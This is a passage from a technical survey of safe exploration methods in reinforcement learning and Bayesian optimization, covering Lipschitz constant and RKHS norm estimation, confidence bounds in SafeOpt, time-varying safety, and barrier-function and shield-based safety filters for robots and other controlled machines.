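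Recent methods for problems with changing states have kept the assumption. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is much faster to compute. Values within the averaging radius λ can differ from the value at the centre by up to L·λ, so the confidence range includes that amount however much data the learner collects. An L that is too low therefore makes the range too narrow around measured places and extends the certified region too far beyond them.

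In a test on a map of Martian terrain, slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the grid. A simulated rover using the algorithm committed no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes committed one. The test used a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.08, which came from an earlier experiment on random maps and wasn't derived from the terrain. The absence of violations doesn't establish that this value was a valid bound for the map.

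### Why measurements cannot certify L

Without noise, the slope between two measured points is at most the true Lipschitz constant L. The largest observed slope is therefore a lower bound on L, but safety requires an upper bound.

Suppose an engineer measures f every 0.1 units and gets 1 every time. Between two neighbouring points, f could still fall to −1 and return to 1, with a slope of 40. Sampling more densely would rule out that drop, but a narrower, steeper one could fit between the new points. No finite set of measurements can rule out a larger constant unless the engineer assumes something more about f.

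Noise can make two nearby measurements differ a lot even where f is flat. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses a rule that allows for bounded noise and picks the smallest constant consistent with the data. The estimate converges to the true constant as data accumulate. With finite data, however, it is at most the true constant, so an algorithm that relies on it may certify too much as safe.

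Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces most general-purpose estimators back to a 1973 rule by Strongin, which multiplies the largest observed slope by a chosen safety factor. The factor does not help in the running example, where all measurements up to x = 3 give a slope of zero, so the estimate is zero whatever its size.

A statistical guarantee that covers most pairs of points isn't enough to ensure safety. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) includes a bound under which about 460 random samples give 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs violate the estimated limit. All the pairs that span a narrow cliff can fall within that 1%. The guarantee also applies to randomly chosen pairs, but a safe exploration algorithm deliberately tries uncertain settings near the edge of the safe region.

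### What the better estimators assume

Some estimators try to infer the largest slope from the distribution of the slopes in the data. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They needed L for the difference between a robot's real behaviour and a learned model of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch.
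2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima.
3. Test whether the fit is plausible, and give up if it is not.
4. Take the fitted upper limit as the estimate of L and add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

The method assumes independent samples from the whole region of interest and a system without randomness. With noise, two samples at the same input can have different outputs, which makes the estimate infinite. The stated probability is exact only as the batches become infinitely large. Passing the test in step 3 means only that the data don't clearly contradict the fit. If a steep region is so narrow that hardly any batch samples it, the maxima look like those of a less steep function. The robot planner needs three such constants, so 95% confidence in each gives only about 86% for the whole plan.

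Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, smooth the distribution of observed slopes with a kernel density estimate, a kind of continuous histogram. Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which the smoothed curve is still above a small cutoff. Smoothing spreads the curve a little beyond the steepest observed slope, so the estimate can exceed every slope in the data. On five one-dimensional test functions, all their estimates were above the true constant. For one function with a true constant of 3.14, 100 samples gave an average estimate of 3.36.

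Their theorem is weaker than these results. It states that, with enough random samples, some pair will probably have a slope only slightly below the true constant, but it does not guarantee that the final estimate is above the true constant. It also assumes that f is twice differentiable and that the region covered by the data contains the steepest slope. The second assumption is in doubt when a learner has seen only the flat part of a function.

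Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how many measurements any estimator needs. The version of the theorem in Huang's thesis concerns noise-free functions of d inputs, each with a range of length M, whose second derivatives never exceed K. An estimator that is accurate to within ε for every such function needs at least

n ≥ (C·M·K/ε)^d

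measurements, where C is 1/20 for ordinary straight-line distance. The product M·K measures how much the slope can change across the range. If M·K is 200 and the estimate must be within 1 of the truth, the minimum is 10 measurements for one input and 10 million for a controller with seven parameters. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose requirements grow at the same rate, so the exponential growth is a property of the problem and not a weakness of current methods.

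Assuming a limit K on how fast the slope changes makes it possible to certify a Lipschitz constant L from samples. In one dimension without noise, the true slope equals the measured slope somewhere between two neighbouring samples. If the samples are a distance s apart, the slope differs from that value by at most K·s anywhere between them, so the true constant is at most the steepest measured slope between neighbours plus K·s. With K = 10 and samples every 0.1, an engineer who measures slopes of up to 2 can safely use L = 3. But few engineers will find K easier to judge than L.

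*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L with the RKHS norm, but the user still needs an upper bound on it.

### Measurements for estimating L must themselves be safe

All these estimators need samples from the whole range, including where the function is steepest. A safe learner is allowed to sample only where it has already certified safety, and it needs L to certify anything beyond its seeds. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that estimating L from trials does not suit problems with hard safety requirements.

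Starting with a large L and lowering it as data arrive does not remove the circularity, because slopes inside the safe region don't limit the slope at its border. In the running example, a learner with L = 20 would move slowly past x = 3 and measure a slope of 2, which is the correct constant. Suppose instead that f falls by 2 per unit up to x = 3.4, where its value is 0.2, and by 10 per unit after that. The measurements up to 3.4 would be the same. If the engineer then lowers L to 2, the learner certifies settings up to 3.5, where the true value is −0.8. Functions such as a drone's tracking score may well become steeper as the system approaches instability.

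Data from other sources can help estimate the Lipschitz constant before exploration begins. Chakrabarty and colleagues use archival data from earlier experiments, which may include failures. A simulator can test unsafe settings without real harm, but its slopes need checking as well as its values. A simulator whose values are always within 0.1 of the true ones can still miss a drop of 0.2 over a distance of 0.01, which is a slope of 20.

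### Safety functions that jump

Some safety functions jump, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a gripper may hold an object until its force falls slightly too low, then drop it. A safety score that records only "crashed" or "did not crash" also jumps, even if the underlying physical behaviour changes smoothly.

Suppose f = 1 up to x = 3.2 and f = −1 immediately after. After a trial at 3.2, the algorithm certifies every setting within 1/L of 3.2 as safe, but all the newly certified settings above 3.2 are unsafe. Raising L shortens this unsafe stretch but never removes it.

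A finite list of settings always has a valid Lipschitz constant, because there is a smallest distance between them. If settings are 0.1 apart and the value drops from 1 to −1 between two neighbours, then L = 20. A value of 1 then certifies only settings within 0.05, so the learner stays at its seed. It should stop at the last setting before the drop, but it is equally stuck at every other setting with a value of 1.

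Fiedler and colleagues point out that their proof also holds under a weaker condition than a slope limit. Any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace the allowance L·d. This covers functions that become infinitely steep at a point without jumping, such as a square root near zero.

The same argument can even allow for jumps if the designer knows that their total size between any two settings is at most J. The rule then subtracts J as well:

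y − E − J − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

With a measured value of 1, no noise, L = 2 and J = 0.4, the learner can certify settings up to 0.3 away. If J is larger than the safety margin at every setting the learner can try, the learner certifies nothing new. This always happens with a score that records only success or failure. A quantity that shrinks gradually before a failure, such as the distance to an obstacle, is a better choice if one is available.

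### Safety that changes over time

Machines wear out and patients' responses change, so a setting that was safe last month may not be safe now. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a circular safe region moves back and forth. The region contains the seed at the start but not at step 30. SafeOpt continued to treat the seed as safe because it never revokes a point's certification.

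Their own algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs a second constant, L(t), which limits how much the safety of any setting can change between step t and step t + 1. It widens every stored interval by this amount at each step before combining it with the latest confidence range. It certifies a setting x′ only if some setting x in the previous certified region satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0,

where the threshold is 0 and ℓ(x) is the current lower end for x. Certificates can now expire. Suppose a setting has a value of 1, L = 2, and safety can fall by at most 0.1 per step. Five steps after the measurement, the value could be as low as 0.5, so the setting can vouch for neighbours at most 0.25 away instead of 0.5. After more than ten steps, that measurement no longer guarantees even the safety of the setting itself.

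The learner therefore has to use trials to remeasure settings it has already tried. If the limit on drift is too high, certificates expire faster than the learner can renew them. In the example, a limit of 1.2 per step would empty the certified region after one step. TVSafeOpt stops when this happens, which leaves open what the machine should do next. A drone may be able to land, but a plant that has to keep running must use a setting that isn't certified.

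If the drift limit is too low, unsafe settings stay certified. For a slow process such as wear, an engineer may be able to justify a limit from maintenance records. But a part breaking causes a sudden change, and any limit large enough to cover it would usually leave no settings certified at once.

Li and colleagues also simulated three gas compressors whose condition changed over several months. TVSafeOpt's certified regions contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered less of the truly safe region.

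## Kernels and norm bounds behind the confidence intervals

Even with a correct Lipschitz constant L, SafeOpt's safety depends on whether its confidence intervals, μ(x) ± βσ(x), are valid. The data, the kernel and the assumed noise level determine the estimate μ and the uncertainty σ, but the multiplier β has to come from a theorem.

### The formula for β

Fiedler and colleagues compare several versions of the theorem. One of them is easy to compute. If the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance λ of at most 1, it reads

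β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. R limits the size of the measurement errors, and for Gaussian errors it can be their standard deviation. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of actions tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, grows as the learner collects data, and it grows fastest when the actions tried are dissimilar.

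Suppose the kernel value of an action with itself is 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 (so λ = 0.01), and δ = 0.01. The second term is then about 3.7 after one measurement and 7.4 after ten measurements at widely separated actions. With B = 10, β rises from 13.7 to 17.4.

The second term, the only one that contains δ, allows for measurement errors. B allows for the values f might take at actions the learner has not tried, so it remains in the formula even if every measurement is perfect. If the true norm is 10 and the engineer assumes 2.5, β is too small by 7.5. The engineer would have to lower δ to about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ to make up the difference after one measurement.

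### What the norm measures

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that a given kernel can build. The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, centred at different inputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with norm ‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

The other members are limits of such sums. A function's norm is large if the function reaches large values, or if it changes a lot between inputs that the kernel treats as similar. Suppose f equals 1 at one input and −1 at another. The smallest possible norm is 1.4 if the kernel value between the inputs is 0, 4.5 if it is 0.9, and 14.1 if it is 0.99. If f instead equals 1 at both inputs, the smallest possible norm at a kernel value of 0.9 is only about 1.03.

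Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use a bound for perfect measurements that shows how the norm limits f between data points. Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the data. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √( ‖f‖² − ‖s‖² ).

If f has norm 10 and s has norm 6, f(x) can differ from s(x) by at most 8σ(x). The norm of s is easy to compute, but it is only a lower limit on the norm of f, because other functions through the same points have larger norms. Similarly, the largest observed slope is only a lower limit on L.

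### Why engineering knowledge does not supply B

An engineer can often find a lower limit on the norm. If the kernel value of every input with itself is 1, f never exceeds its norm, so a score that reaches 5 has a norm of at least 5. But a limit on the score gives no upper limit on the norm, because a function with small values can still have a large norm if it oscillates rapidly.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm. Some define it as a limit over finer and finer samples of f. Others break f into frequencies and give more weight to the high ones, so that the norm resembles a measure of energy. These results are useful in theory, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic, non-trivial case in which anyone has used them to derive a numerical upper bound from practical knowledge. They suggest the problem has received little attention because many other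 kernel methods only need the norm to be finite and never use its value.

A function's norm is hard to guess even when the function is known exactly. Wenzel and colleagues list norms under three kernels of increasing smoothness from the Matérn family, a common choice in robotics. For the sine wave sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, the norms are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. For the curve exp(−0.5x) they are 1.74, 1.85 and 1.39, so a smoother kernel does not consistently raise or lower the norm. The steepest slope of each curve does not depend on the kernel, which is one reason L is easier to discuss.

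New methods still assume a known B. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a limit on the model's error, in the form of a limit on an RKHS norm. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends a bounded norm as a standard regularity condition. It adds that if the kernel is not expressive enough, the guarantee holds for the best approximation the kernel can build. The real system may behave differently from that approximation.

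### Experiments with a β that is too small

The usual rule of thumb is to set β to a constant, most often 2 or 3 according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first checked the confidence ranges without running SafeOpt. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements each and checked whether the ranges with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the ranges missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. The inputs lay between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2, so some of the misses may have been far from any data.

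They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that a sizeable part of the range was unsafe. They gave SafeOpt safe starting points, the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope on a fine grid. They varied only the rule for β, using δ = 0.01 wherever they applied the formula.

| Rule for β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000, worst function | Unsafe runs, average over 100 functions | Runs that never started exploring |
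|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 | 3.95% | 1.9% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 | 0.86% | 3.2% |
| Formula with B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0% | 30.4% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0% | 68.3% |

The theorem bounds the failure rate at δ, here 1%, for every function that satisfies its assumptions. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was just below 1%, but the rate on the worst function was 13%. An engineer tuning one machine faces one function and cannot tell in advance whether it is typical or among the worst.

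### A very large B is no cure

The last two rows of the table show that caution can prevent exploration. SafeOpt never started exploring in nearly a third of the runs when the norm bound was set to the true norm, and in two thirds when it was set to twice the true norm.

In the example with noise of 0.1, one measurement at the seed leaves an uncertainty σ of about 0.1. With B = 10, the lower end of the range is about 1.4 below the estimate, and with B = 20 it is about 2.4 below, which may leave no margin for certifying a neighbour. Repeating the measurement narrows the range, but a seed with a small safety margin may need more repetitions than the engineer can make.

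It is also unclear what counts as a very large B. A value of 20 would be generous for the sine wave under the first Matérn kernel and much too low under the third. Fiedler and colleagues therefore doubt that users can recognise a conservative value.

Even the true norm can make SafeOpt too cautious, because it depends on the function's behavior at all settings, including those the learner should never try. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the distance slowly shrinks, but with *a* = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. The outcome therefore changes steeply around *a* = 1, and this steep part can dominate the norm. SafeOpt then uses wide confidence intervals everywhere, even where the function is smooth.

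### A wrong kernel is a separate error

Most kernels have a length scale, the distance over which function values remain strongly related. If the engineer sets it too long, the Gaussian process infers too much from each measurement about distant actions, so σ is too small between measurements.

A wrong length scale also changes the norm. In the earlier example, f equals 1 and −1 at two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9 between them, so its norm is at least 4.5. If the kernel is squared exponential, making the length scale four times longer raises the kernel value between these inputs to about 0.993 and the minimum norm to 17.5. A limit of B = 10 that was correct for the first kernel may therefore be false for the second. The longer length scale also makes σ smaller, even though the larger norm calls for a larger β.

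Some functions have no finite norm under the wrong kernel, so no value of B is valid for them. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes the finite-norm assumption as mild, because many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Fiedler and colleagues accept this property but say that belonging to the RKHS is a much stricter requirement. A close approximation may have a very large norm, so knowing that one exists does not give the engineer a usable B.

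Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the true norm but a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the average rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, but both are roughly ten times the rate δ allows. A length scale five times too short slowed the search instead. When they kept the correct length scale but used a different type of kernel, performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel type.

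*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* reports a similar test with noiseless measurements and a length scale three times too long. B equaled the norm under the correct kernel. For much of a 50-trial run, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials up to that point had been unsafe. With noisy measurements, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the noise was large, because this widened its confidence intervals.

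Wrong kernel settings have also led to unsafe trials in applied work. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites a 2019 example by Wischnewski and colleagues. Many later users fixed the settings in advance, but the review notes that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, an algorithm can gradually shorten the length scale and raise B until the model class contains the function. This does not ensure safety, because the learner may try unsafe actions before the class is large enough, and nobody knows when it has reached that size.

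### Why shortcuts often work on robots

The shortcuts have worked well in practice. Besides the quadrotor and the Furuta pendulum, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* lists applications to rotational drives and walking robots. It says a constant β may still give usefully cautious behaviour.

This record is compatible with the failures in simulation. If 3.95% of runs are unsafe, as they were on average with β = 2, ten separate projects with one run each have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no violation. A few hardware runs are too few to reveal such failure rates, which the simulations measured with 10,000 runs per function.

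The functions in the simulations were probably harder too. Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale of about 0.14 on a range of length 4, so their functions had many bumps, and they gave SafeOpt the same length scale. Robotics researchers often choose short length scales. If the true function is smoother than the kernel implies, the ranges are wider than necessary, which can compensate for a small β. The simulations also counted every trial below the threshold as a violation, but a robot controller that scores slightly too low may do no damage.

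A robotics team can sometimes crash a cheap machine a few times and then adjust β. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different algorithm, because hard safety does not allow a tuning phase. The success of β = 2 on drones is therefore a weak reason to use it on a patient, whose response may be less smooth than the engineer expects and for whom even the first safety violation matters.

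### Estimating the norm from data

Several algorithms estimate B during the run instead of asking the user for it. The first to do so within safe Bayesian optimization was *PACSBO*. It works as follows:

1. A small neural network predicts the norm of f from the norm of the current estimate μ and the density of the data. Its training data come from artificial functions with known norms.
2. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements, up to noise, and computes their norms.
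3. It accepts the prediction as B if it exceeds the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise it generates more functions.
4. If the prediction still fails once the algorithm has generated the maximum number of functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

According to the theorem, an accepted B is probably at least the true norm of f, assuming that random functions of this kind have at least that norm on average. This assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few data and the random functions vary too little. In an example with a true norm of 1, B had to exceed 5.71 with five measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

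In one test the true norm was 2 and SafeOpt used B = 0.4, which led to unsafe trials. PACSBO stayed safe, although its random functions were also much too smooth. The theorem offers little support here, so the result depended on the neural network's prediction. PACSBO also explored settings for a real Furuta pendulum without a failure in 15 samples. The paper proves a result about the norm estimate but leaves the safety of the complete algorithm to future work.

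*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplies that proof under a different assumption, that the norm of f is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the norms of the random functions. If the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, the true norm is unlikely to rank near the top. With the settings used in the experiments, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and take the next largest as B. With 99% confidence, this B is at least the true norm with probability 0.9. After allowing for measurement noise with δ = 0.01, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. SafeOpt's guarantee is 99% for the same δ, but it requires the user to know B already.

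The researchers tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it fell below the true norm for two of them, well within the 10% allowed. The test favours the method because the 200 functions were constructed in much the same way as the random ones. The researchers also compared the complete algorithm with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a four-legged walker with eight parameters. For each task, they trained a policy in a simulator, changed the environment, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing, and let the algorithm correct the policy. Their algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward on all six tasks. With a small B, SafeOpt often violated the constraint, for instance by crashing the lander. With a large B, it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

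Part of this improvement comes from local norms. The algorithm estimates a separate norm in small cubes around the data, so a steep region elsewhere does not widen the ranges near the seed. It also safely tuned a real Furuta pendulum over 30 trials.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in its assumption. In the original problem, f is one fixed function, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. The designer generates the random functions by choosing how many kernel copies to add and how large their weights may be. If the true function has a cliff that this procedure almost never produces, its norm is not a typical draw and the theorem does not apply. The designer no longer guesses B but has to choose a probability distribution over functions, which is also a structural prior.

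### Sampling whole functions instead

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a distribution instead of a norm bound. At each step, the algorithm draws many functions from the distribution, adjusts them to fit the data and records the highest and lowest value at every setting. This range replaces μ ± βσ. If the true function is another independent draw from the same distribution, it probably lies inside the range at every setting.

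The method needs many samples. Its basic theorem requires more than 2,000 at each step for one unknown function on a list of 100 settings, with a 10% chance of missing the true function. A refined version may give narrower ranges. The designer can also include functions that jump, which few other methods in this field can handle. The researchers used the method to tune a Furuta pendulum over 20 iterations without a violation.

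Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee differs from SafeOpt's. SafeOpt's theorem covers every function with a norm of at most B, whereas theirs gives a probability over functions, so a particular function may be much riskier than the average suggests. If the distribution contains no functions with jumps, the sampled range gives no protection against a function that has one.

### Extrapolating from dense samples

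Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm while still treating f as fixed. As the grid of measurements becomes finer, the smallest norm of any function through the data rises towards the true norm. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate. Their first algorithm fits a curve to this rise and extrapolates it to an infinitely fine grid. Their second uses the changes between successive grids to estimate an upper limit on the norm.

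The researchers compared the second algorithm's results with 16 exactly known norms. The result was at or above the true value in 15 cases, to the precision given, and less than 0.002% below it in the other. The theory describes the limit of infinitely dense data, so both algorithms remain partly heuristic on a finite grid, as the researchers say.

The method needs noise-free measurements from the whole range, up to 513 points in the one-dimensional tests and 6,561 in two dimensions, and assumes that all of them are safe to take. This suits the researchers' example of replacing a slow control program for a chemical reactor with a faster approximation, because a computer can evaluate the original program anywhere without running the reactor. A safe learner cannot measure an unknown machine this way. The researchers leave noisy or restricted measurements to future work.

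The designer can also use meta-learning, fitting the Gaussian process model to data from similar tasks before starting on the new one. This requires assuming that the new task resembles the earlier ones. That assumption may be reasonable for drones of the same design but is harder to justify for a patient with unusual sensitivity. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* describes an earlier method of this kind and notes that it has no formal safety guarantee.

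### Accepting a fixed rate of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* needs neither B nor a correct kernel. It keeps the share of unsafe trials in the run at or below the user's target α, which must be above zero. Online conformal prediction methods adjust the width of a prediction range according to how often recent predictions failed. This algorithm adjusts β according to how many trials have been unsafe.

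The algorithm keeps a running score D. After each trial it adds

η · (e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is an internal target below α. A higher D gives a larger β. Once D reaches 1, β becomes infinite, so the learner may try only its seeds until D falls below 1 again. Since the seeds are safe by assumption, violations cannot accumulate beyond the limit. The proof does not use any property of the safety function, so it also covers functions that jump.

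Suppose a run has 20 trials, α = 0.1, η = 2 and D starts at 0. The algorithm's formula then gives a ≈ 0.026. One unsafe trial raises D by about 1.95, and each safe trial lowers it by only about 0.05. After a single violation, the learner has to stay with its seeds for the rest of the run, although α would allow two violations. The limit holds, but the learner may have little chance to explore.

When measurements are noisy, a trial can be unsafe even if its measured value is above the threshold. The algorithm therefore treats a trial as unsafe unless its measured value is above the threshold by at least a set margin. To set the margin, the user needs a known limit on how often large errors occur, or a sample of errors from which to estimate one. The violation rate then stays within α with a probability the user also chooses.

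In tests where the length scale was three times too long, the method stayed within its 30% limit throughout the run. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible score, while SafeOpt reached 94.5%. A bad kernel can still make the search less efficient, but it cannot push the violation rate above α.

The guarantee limits the number of violations but not their severity. That is enough for film recommendation, one of the paper's applications. With a nerve stimulator, α = 0.1 would allow five harmful pulses in 50 trials, and the algorithm becomes more cautious only after a harmful pulse. Setting α close to zero leaves the algorithm almost no room for error, so it spends nearly the whole run at its seeds and does not achieve hard safety together with exploration.

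## Known dynamics and bounded model error

When actions change the state, limits on the safety function are not enough. The learner must also predict where its actions lead, because a state can be safe now but make a later failure unavoidable. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away has not hit anything yet. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable.

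*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state viable if some policy can avoid failure for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The car's state is viable at 12 metres from the wall. On a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the same state is not viable. Even if a sensor measures the distance exactly, the learner can be wrong about whether the car can stop in time, because that also depends on the brakes.

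### Known transitions with unknown safety values

The return checks of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, like those of Murali and colleagues, rely on knowing exactly where each action leads, with only the safety values unknown.

If the assumed transitions are wrong, the learner can end up in an uncertified state even if every certificate is correct. Suppose a rover's only certified route is one map cell wide, and its wheels slip sideways on 2% of moves. Over 50 moves, it has about a 64% chance of leaving the route at least once. The δ in the safety theorem doesn't include this risk.

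### A nominal model with an error bound

Many control methods start from a nominal model, which is the designer's best guess at the dynamics, and a limit on its error. Consider a system whose next position is

x′ = x + b·u,

where x is the current position, u is the input and b is the strength of the actuator. The position must not exceed 1, and the system is at 0.5. The designer believes that b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A robust controller allows an input only if it is safe for every b in this range. For positive inputs the worst case is b = 1.2, so the largest allowed input is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. If the true b is 1.6, this input moves the system to about 1.17, well past the limit.

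Robust predictive control applies the same test to a sequence of planned inputs. It carries out the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Each plan must end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise a plan could respect the limit at every step and still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable.

Prediction errors build up along a plan. Suppose the model can be wrong by up to 0.05 at each step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by 1.2. If the plan fixes its inputs in advance, the position is uncertain by 0.37 after five steps and by 1.30 after ten. A ten-step plan would then need a margin larger than the distance from 0 to the limit.

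Koller and colleagues combined predictive control with a learned model in 2018. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues observe that such methods generally don't guarantee that the model becomes accurate enough. Their own method keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a plan only if every model predicts that the system will stay within its limits and return to the safe set. Among these plans, it looks for one that at least one model predicts will reach an informative state. The system then either reaches that state, where the learner gets the measurement it wanted, or goes somewhere else, which gives the learner evidence against that model.

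Another approach certifies safety with a Lyapunov function, which, like energy, falls over time under a suitable controller. A system that starts below a certain value of the function stays below it. Yang and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and others that checks this condition with a Gaussian process model of the dynamics and expands the certified region as data arrive. If the model's confidence ranges miss the true dynamics, the function may rise where the learner has certified that it falls.

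### Barrier functions and shields

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones, often with the nearest action that passes the check. Safety depends on the filter, so the policy can be any program.

Many filters use a control barrier function B, which is zero or more in the permitted region and negative outside it. One common version accepts an action only if

B(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·B(x),

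where α lies between 0 and 1. The margin to the limit can therefore shrink by at most a fraction α at each step. In the example, B(x) = 1 − x measures the distance to the limit. With α = 0.5 and b believed to be at most 1.2, the largest allowed input at x = 0.5 is about 0.208. If the true b is 1.6, the system moves to 0.83 and remains safe. At each later step in which the filter allows the largest input, the margin shrinks by two-thirds instead of half, but it never reaches zero. This filter fails only if b exceeds 2.4. In exchange for this tolerance, the system approaches the limit more slowly.

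The designer needs knowledge of the dynamics to find a suitable B. For the car, B can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, since distance alone is still positive when the car can no longer stop in time. But to calculate the stopping distance, the designer must know how strong the brakes are. At 12 metres from the wall, the margin is 2 metres with the assumed brakes but −0.5 metres on the wet road. Eisele and colleagues note that filters based on barrier functions generally need a nominal model or a given set of viable states. Yang and colleagues add that hand-designed filters usually restrict the policy too much.

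A shield can use a finite table instead of a formula. The designer divides the possible states into cells and lists every cell to which each action might lead. An algorithm then works out what to block:

1. Delete every cell that violates the constraint.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a deleted cell.
3. Delete every cell that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

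The shield allows only the remaining actions. The table must list every transition that can occur, because a single missing entry can cause the shield to allow an action that leads to a doomed state. It must also cover every state within a cell, since those states may behave differently.

Yang and colleagues find their safe region with a similar calculation. One of their tests used a pendulum with 441 states and 7 actions, or 3,087 state-action pairs. The algorithm had no violations, but the researchers had rounded the pendulum's motion to the grid of states, so the test did not measure the error that rounding would cause on a real pendulum.

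Such tables quickly become too large. Eisele and colleagues simulated a walking robot with 17 state dimensions, and ten cells per dimension would give 10¹⁷ cells. They instead trained a neural network as the filter, using a learned model of the dynamics made up of several networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The filter keeps the robot away from both failures and regions where this ensemble is uncertain. As the robot collects data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter allows more actions. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a related filter that plans ahead at each decision instead of being trained in advance.

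On the walking robot and a cart-and-pole balancing task, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. In the balancing task, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. This is strong evidence that the filter helps, but the filter doesn't provide hard safety. Eisele and colleagues say that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the regions where it is certain. The networks can agree and still share the same error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) usefully recommends comparing the model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a violation.

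### When no algorithm can be safe

With too little prior knowledge, the task can be impossible. Suppose the dynamics are now

x′ = 1.2x + b·u,

so the position grows by 20% per step unless an input counteracts it. The limit is still 1, and the system is at 0.9. Without an input it would reach 1.08, so the learner has to push it back. But b is either 1 or −1, and the learner doesn't know which. If b = 1, the input must be −0.08 or lower. If b = −1, it must be 0.08 or higher. No input is safe in both cases, so no algorithm can guarantee safety. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because any learner still has at least a 50% chance of failing in one of the two cases.

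A learner that knew b could stay safe at 0.9. A learner that didn't know b could also stay safe if it started at 0.8 with exact measurements and no limit on its inputs. A test input of 0.04 would move the system to 1.00 if b = 1 and to 0.92 if b = −1. The learner would then know b and could push the system back. Doing nothing can be the wrong choice for a cautious learner. If it waited for one step at 0.8, the system would drift to 0.96, where no input is safe for both values of b.

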